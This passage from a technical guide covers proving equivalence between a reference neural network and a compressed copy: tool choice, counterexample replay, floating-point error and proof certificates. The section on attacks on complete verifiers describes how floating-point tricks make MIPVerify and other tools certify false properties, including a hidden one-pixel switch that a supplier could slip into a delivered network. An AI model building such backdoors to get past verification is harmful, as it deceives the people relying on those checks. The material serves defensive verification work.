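For top-1 queries, tracking the difference reduced the number of proofs from 895 to 885 and the number of counterexamples from 74 to 53, because even a very tight bound on the difference cannot determine the class where R's margin is almost 0. For example, if the gap between two scores changes by at most 0.001 and R's gap may be 0, then T's gap may be −0.001, and the class may change.

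Delta-top-1 equivalence leaves those inputs out, so tracking can help. On the particle-jet classifiers, with ten minutes per query, VeryDiff proved it for 77 queries and α,β-CROWN for 18. VeryDiff took 300 seconds for one proof at δ = 0.9. On the same query, the version without tracking made four times as many splits but had covered only 19 percent of the region after ten minutes.

#### Why VeryDiff is not complete

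VeryDiff splits a region by halving it along one input, and the cuts may never fall on the boundaries between cells. For example, R and T_1 are exactly equivalent on the region from 0 to 3, and both change slope at x = 1. Repeated halving puts cuts at points such as 1.5, 0.75 and 1.125, but never at exactly 1. Some interval therefore always contains 1 in its interior. Both unstable neurons need an approximation on that interval, so the bound on the difference stays above 0. A verifier that only halves the region can never prove that the two networks are exactly equivalent.

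However, it can prove epsilon-equivalence for any positive ε, because the approximation errors shrink along with the intervals. In exact arithmetic, incompleteness matters for epsilon queries mainly when the largest difference equals ε. The practical obstacle is the number of boxes, since halving every input's interval once produces 32 boxes for five inputs and more than 10^236 for 784.

### How large the networks can be

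In the 2024 tests, Teuber and colleagues pruned 21 or 51 percent of the weights of their digit classifiers, retrained them and posed 3,200 epsilon queries on balls and pixel regions. VeryDiff proved equivalence for 484, found counterexamples for 310 and left the other three quarters undecided after two minutes each. The largest networks had three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, but these totals also include much smaller networks. For an earlier top-1 benchmark, Teuber and colleagues left out the three-layer network because it would have taken too much computation.

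The annual verification competition provides little direct evidence about equivalence, because its rankings combine many kinds of queries. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for eight teams on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the participants chose their own settings before they saw the final tests. Comparing equivalence methods under those rules would remove the main doubts about the 2024 results.

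VNN-LIB 2.0 should make such a comparison easier to organize, because a query can name both networks. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues had to build a product network for each query to α,β-CROWN and Marabou. For class comparisons, α,β-CROWN also needed an extra output layer with one output for every ordered pair of classes.

### An order of work

A good first step is to look for counterexamples, since this takes the least time and many equivalence claims are false. This means running both networks on the test data, the centre of the region and a few thousand random inputs, then trying an attack, which starts at some input and moves in the direction that increases the violation. For the top-1 query on R and T_0.9, random sampling can easily miss the interval from 7/9 to 0.8. An attack that starts at x = 0.5 increases x to raise T_0.9's first score, and reaches the disagreement at 7/9, before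 R changes class. Attacks can stall where the difference is flat, as it is for every x above 1 in this example, so they need several starting points.

If no counterexample turns up, the next step is to compute bounds without splitting. This may prove the property, particularly for a large ε. For epsilon-equivalence, if R and T have matching neurons, it helps to track the differences between those neurons. For top-1 equivalence, the first thing to check is whether R assigns a single class to the whole region, because the question then reduces to one about T alone. The bounds also show how many neurons may be unstable.

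The choice of a method for the remaining queries depends on the input dimension, the unstable neurons and the similarity of the weights:

| Situation | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Similar weights, epsilon-equivalence | VeryDiff, followed by a complete method for the parts it leaves open |
| About five inputs | α,β-CROWN or Marabou on the product network; NNEquiv if the full set of counterexamples is useful |
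| Many inputs, few unstable neurons | Mixed-integer programming |
| Many inputs, many unstable neurons | α,β-CROWN, preferably on a graphics processor, with smaller regions if it times out |
| Integer arithmetic | A SAT or bit-vector encoding, or a tool made for quantized networks |

The advice for five inputs is based on results for pruned networks that kept their original structure. For student networks with a different structure, the direct evidence is the 2021 comparison, which favours path enumeration over mixed-integer programming but did not include α,β-CROWN or Marabou. Teuber and colleagues mention QEBVerif as a sound and complete tool for quantized networks.

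If a verifier that splits the region runs out of time, it has still proved the property on every piece it finished. The engineer can approve T for those pieces and send all other inputs to R. It may be possible to prove more by dividing the rest into smaller regions, or by accepting a larger ε if the application allows it. If a proof isn't feasible, a weaker alternative is a probabilistic certificate like those *SimCert* offers for compressed networks.

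## Checking the solver's verdict

Given an equivalence query, a verifier returns "equivalent" or "not equivalent", or runs out of time. An engineer can check a "not equivalent" verdict almost instantly by running R and T on the verifier's counterexample. An "equivalent" verdict can't be checked this way because it covers infinitely many inputs.

### Replaying a counterexample

The replay should use the deployed files, number format, hardware and tie-break, because the verifier worked on a simplified model of them. It should first round the input to the deployed format and check that the rounded input is still in the region. For the running pair, an exact solver may return 7/9, which has no finite binary expansion, so the networks will receive a neighbouring number. The replay should then run both networks and test the property on their outputs.

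If the property fails on the solver's counterexample, the networks are not equivalent, even if the tool made errors in finding it. If the property holds there, the counterexample is spurious, but a real one may exist elsewhere. Tools that approximate the networks often produce spurious counterexamples. For example, VeryDiff's linear program for top-1 equivalence allows outputs that neither network can produce, so when its maximum is positive, Teuber and colleagues check whether the counterexample is spurious.

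A replay can also contradict a correct verdict. Over the real numbers, R and T_0.9 fail strict epsilon-equivalence with ε = 0.1, but only at x = 0, where their outputs differ by exactly 0.1. In double precision (64-bit), 1 − 0.9 gives 0.09999999999999998, so the pair passes. A tolerance this close to the largest difference is a poor choice because rounding error can change the result.

### When the counterexample is a tie

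For top-1 equivalence, the linear program on the first cell returned x = 0.8, where R's scores tie. T_0.9's scores there are (0.82, 0.8), so the networks agree if ties go to the first class and disagree if they go to the second.

The program returns a tie because it searches all inputs where R's second score is at least as high as its first. These include inputs where the two scores are equal, which is where the violation is largest. At x = 0.79, the networks disagree under every tie rule. The second score is 0.8 in both, but the first is 0.79 in R and 0.811 in T_0.9, so R picks the second output and T_0.9 picks the first.

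A second linear program can find such a move automatically. It maximizes a number s subject to

R(x)_k − R(x)_i ≥ s for every other class i, and T(x)_j − T(x)_k ≥ s,

where k is the class that R chooses and j is a class that beats it in T. In the running example, s can be at most 0.8 − x and at most 0.9x − 0.7. These limits meet at x = 15/19, about 0.789, where s is about 0.0105. This is the clearest disagreement in the cell, and the least likely to vanish in a replay.

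If the best s is 0, every disagreement in the cell involves a tie, and the search has to move on to the other cells. Sometimes the same is true of every cell. Suppose the region is the interval from 1 to 2, R's second score is 1 instead of 0.8, and compression has lowered T's to 0.99. R then ties on the whole region, while T always chooses the first class. The report should list the inputs where R ties as the only ones where the networks can disagree, and give the result under the deployed tie-break. Here the networks are equivalent if ties go to the first class, and disagree everywhere if ties go to the second.

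### When there is no verdict

A timeout, an "unknown", a crash or an output of NaN ("not a number") is not evidence of equivalence. But an unfinished search may still have produced useful bounds. For the running pair, the first relaxation of the mixed-integer program limits T_0.9's excess over R to 0.5, and evaluating the networks at x = 0 gives an excess of 0.1. It is worth reporting both numbers, because the upper bound may be small enough for the application.

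### Rounding and solver tolerances

A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, and so do most solvers, although the methods themselves assume real numbers.

Rounding can make two networks give different outputs even if they are exactly equivalent over the reals. At x = 0.1, the first output of R is 0.1, while T_1 computes 1 − (1 − 0.1), which gives 0.09999999999999998 in double precision.

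Solvers also accept small violations of their constraints. Gurobi's default settings, for example, let a binary variable be 0.00001 instead of 0. The constraint p ≤ u · a then allows a neuron that is off to output up to 0.00001 · u. With the tight bound u = 1, this error is at most 0.00001. With bounds of −10,000 and 10,000, p can reach 0.1 at x = 0, and the solver may report a maximum deviation of 0.2, twice the true one. Tight neuron bounds therefore make the solver's results more reliable, in addition to making it faster.

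A replay at x = 0 would expose this error. If the solver makes the opposite error and discards a subproblem that contains a real counterexample, there is nothing to replay. Mixed-integer solvers stop once their best solution is close enough to their upper bound. A proof of epsilon-equivalence should compare ε with the upper bound, since the true maximum may be slightly above the best solution found.

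### Attacks on complete verifiers

Two groups have shown that such errors can make a complete verifier certify a false property. Both attacked robustness checks run with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer tool by Tjeng and colleagues.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, left the network unchanged and searched for inputs that contradicted the verifier's certificate. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify, running on Gurobi, had certified as robust. They darkened each image until it was barely still certified, then used the verifier to find the image in the certified region with the smallest margin. They added random noise of about 0.0000002 per pixel to that image, staying inside the region, until the network gave a different answer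 when run.

They tried this on five convolution implementations in the PyTorch framework, 320 cases in total, and in 82 cases found an image that contradicted the certificate. Winograd convolution, a fast GPU algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these. Even in the first layer, the five implementations gave slightly different outputs for the same weights, so each is in effect a separate network, equivalent to the others only in exact real arithmetic.

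CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, did better in this test. It certified 29 of the 32 original digit images. It certified none of the darkened ones, because its loose bounds happened to leave a safety margin. When Jia and Rinard could also choose the weights, they fooled CROWN too.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) presents a network designed to make a verifier return a wrong verdict. One of its neurons adds a huge number ω, then −ω, then 1, so the true sum is 1. Double precision keeps only 53 significant bits, so if ω is above 2^53 and a solver adds the 1 to ω first, the 1 can be lost to rounding and the sum becomes 0. The network itself adds the terms in an order that gives 1, but users can't control the order in which a commercial solver adds them.

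The tests covered 500 random values of another parameter, each with 17 sizes of ω. In every case, the network assigned both classes somewhere in the input range, but MIPVerify found only one, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. Spreading ω over 20 or 50 layers of ordinary-looking weights hid the attack, which still nearly always worked.

They then used the trap as a switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would have predicted. MIPVerify reported that small changes could cause an error on 4.38 percent of the test images, the same as for the original network, when the correct figure was 100 percent.

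If a supplier uses this attack and delivers the altered network as T, comparing it with the original R should reveal the switch, but a verifier that makes the same rounding error may call them equivalent. A separate search for counterexamples is worthwhile but not sufficient, because two standard attacks that found the one-pixel switch both missed a version triggered by a pattern of nine pixels.

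#### Whether the tools have changed

The problem also affected verifiers other than MIPVerify. In preliminary tests by Zombori and colleagues, Neurify wrongly certified all 1,000 test images for the altered classifier, and nnenum certified 180 of 980. RefinePoly certified 33 of 980, although it builds on a method whose developers claim floating-point soundness. ReluVal handled the simple alteration correctly, but its code also contained unreliable arithmetic.

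Neither paper reports a repair to MIPVerify. Zombori and colleagues instead changed the network, adding random noise of up to one part in a billion to every weight so that the two huge terms no longer cancel. The switch stopped working in about half of the noisy copies. In a copy where it still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The noise didn't affect accuracy, but it generally breaks exact equivalence, so this defence suits epsilon claims. The noisy copy is then the one to approve and deploy.

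Verifiers in general do not appear to have solved the problem since. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues still listed nnenum, Marabou and the CROWN family among the tools that lack a principled argument for floating-point soundness. Both groups that attacked verifiers published their code, so a user can test a particular verifier release against the attacks.

### What equivalence tools do about rounding

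Teuber and colleagues ran into these errors with no attacker involved while developing NNEquiv in 2021. In one case, a linear-programming solver returned very different maxima for the same problem, depending on earlier requests, or reported that it was infeasible. They attribute this to very small feasible sets, such as the sliver cells that nearly identical neurons create.

If the solver wrongly reports a branch as infeasible, the tool drops the branch along with any counterexample in it. To reduce this risk, NNEquiv uses 64-bit numbers and drops a branch only after an exact solver, which works with fractions, confirms that it is infeasible. According to Teuber and colleagues, this can mitigate most numerical problems. It doesn't remove them all, because the constraints come from rounded matrix products.

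A 2024 paper says that no available equivalence tool has a principled argument about floating-point arithmetic, so it leaves out an established benchmark of networks with weights truncated to 16 bits.

Some tools use outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval contains the exact real-number value. Teuber and colleagues object that this ignores the rounding errors the network makes when it runs. For T_1, a tool that keeps bounds as formulas can simplify 1 − (1 − x) to x. Its interval at x = 0.1 then contains little more than 0.1, but the deployed network outputs 0.09999999999999998, which lies outside it.

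The order of operations causes a similar problem even without simplification. Slides by the automotive supplier Continental (February 2026) give the example of adding 1, 1 and 2^53. Adding the two 1s first gives 2^53 + 2, and outward rounding in that order produces an interval containing only this number. A network that starts by adding 2^53 and a 1 outputs 2^53, which is outside the interval. The slides list as upcoming work a verifier that can handle different orders.

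Jia and Rinard discuss three other remedies. Exact mixed-integer solvers are probably too slow, and their results apply only to networks that also compute exactly. Solvers with conservative rounding are more practical, but their results depend on how the network computes its sums. The third remedy is to make the network discrete. If every exact sum is a multiple of some step g and the rounding error is always below g/2, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum on any hardware. Binarized and integer networks avoid the problem this way, provided the verifier models their arithmetic correctly.

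### What a real-number proof guarantees in deployment

#### Exact equivalence

Two networks proved equal over the reals can still produce different bits in floating point, as R and T_1 do at x = 0.1. The difference is tiny. When x is below 0.5, rounding 1 − x in double precision introduces an error of at most 2^(−54), about 6 × 10^(−17), and the other operations are exact. For x from 0.5 to 2, every operation is exact. If users need identical bits, the proof has to model the deployed arithmetic, for instance with bit vectors.

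#### Epsilon-equivalence

Suppose rounding changes each output by at most e_R in R and e_T in T. If the real outputs differ by less than ε′ in the L-infinity norm, the deployed ones differ by less than

ε′ + e_R + e_T.

To guarantee a tolerance ε in deployment, the verifier should therefore prove the property for ε − e_R − e_T, minus an allowance for its own error. This works only if ε exceeds the sum of all these errors.

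By a standard bound, a neuron that adds n products in any order has a rounding error of at most about n · u times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is about 0.00000006 in single precision (32 bits). For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 10, the error is at most about 0.0006. Later layers can amplify this error, and algorithms such as Winograd convolution need their own bound. Jia and Rinard warn against guessing an allowance for rounding error, for example by verifying a robustness radius of 0.1 and claiming 0.09999. The smaller radius is not guaranteed without proven error bounds.

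#### Top-1 equivalence

A class can change wherever the margin is smaller than the rounding errors. If deployed R chooses class k, its real score for k may still be up to 2e_R below another score. Deployed T is certain to choose k as well only if its real score for k leads every other by more than 2e_T. The verifier would therefore have to prove that

if R(x)_k ≥ R(x)_j − 2e_R for all j, then T(x)_k > T(x)_j + 2e_T for all other j.

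Where R's margin is 2e_R or less, two classes meet the first condition, so each would have to score higher than the other in T, which is impossible. This stronger property therefore fails on any region that contains part of R's decision boundary. It can hold on regions where R's top class is always the same and leads by a sufficient margin. A suitable version of delta-top-1 equivalence can also exclude the risky inputs.

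### Proof certificates

A verifier can make an "equivalent" verdict checkable by recording a proof that each branch contains no counterexample. For linear constraints, the proof is a list of nonnegative multipliers. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives the bound that rules out a counterexample.

Take the proof that T_0.9 exceeds R by less than 0.2, where p and q are again the outputs of ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x). The excess is 1 − x + p − 0.9q, and the search splits on R's neuron:

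| Branch | Constraints and multipliers | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| R's neuron off | 1 × (p ≤ 0), 0.9 × (q ≥ 1 − x), 0.1 × (x ≥ 0) | excess ≤ 0.1 |
| R's neuron on | 1 × (p ≤ x − 1), 0.9 × (q ≥ 0) | excess ≤ 0 |

A checker confirms that the two branches cover every case, then does the additions in exact fractions. The solver that found the multipliers doesn't have to be exact. If it returned 0.8999 instead of 0.9 in the first branch, the checker could correct for this by adding 0.0001 × (q ≥ 0) and 0.0001 × (x ≥ 0). The bound would then be 0.1001, still well below 0.2.

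Marabou's certificates are of this kind. Researchers wrote a checker for them in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, so they could prove properties of the checker itself. A certificate can be very long because every branch of the search needs an entry.

Even a valid certificate covers only the query the checker received. The checker would not catch an error in translating the networks into constraints, or the effects of rounding in the deployed networks if the constraints describe real arithmetic. Without a certificate, the best check is to run a second verifier that uses a different method and solver. It also helps to test whether the tool finds a known, small disagreement between two networks.

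### What an equivalence claim must state

Someone who has to judge a claim needs enough detail to repeat the verification. For R and T_0.9, a complete claim could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Networks | R and T_0.9, with the exact weights |
| Property | Epsilon-equivalence |
| Norm and outputs | L-infinity, on both scores, without softmax |
| Tolerance | Difference strictly less than 0.11 |
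| Tie rule | Not needed here; for top-1, the deployed tie-break and any minimum margin |
| Input region | 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| Arithmetic | Proof over the reals; networks run in double precision; rounding errors far below the spare 0.01 |
| Tool and version | Calculated by hand; otherwise the verifier, solver, versions and tolerances |
| Verdict | Proved on the whole region; otherwise the parts proved, refuted and left open |

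The solver's version matters because its internals can determine the result. For this reason, Zombori and colleagues list every component they used, including MIPVerify 0.2.3 and Gurobi 9.0.2. A claim that the networks are not equivalent should also include the counterexample and both networks' outputs on it.
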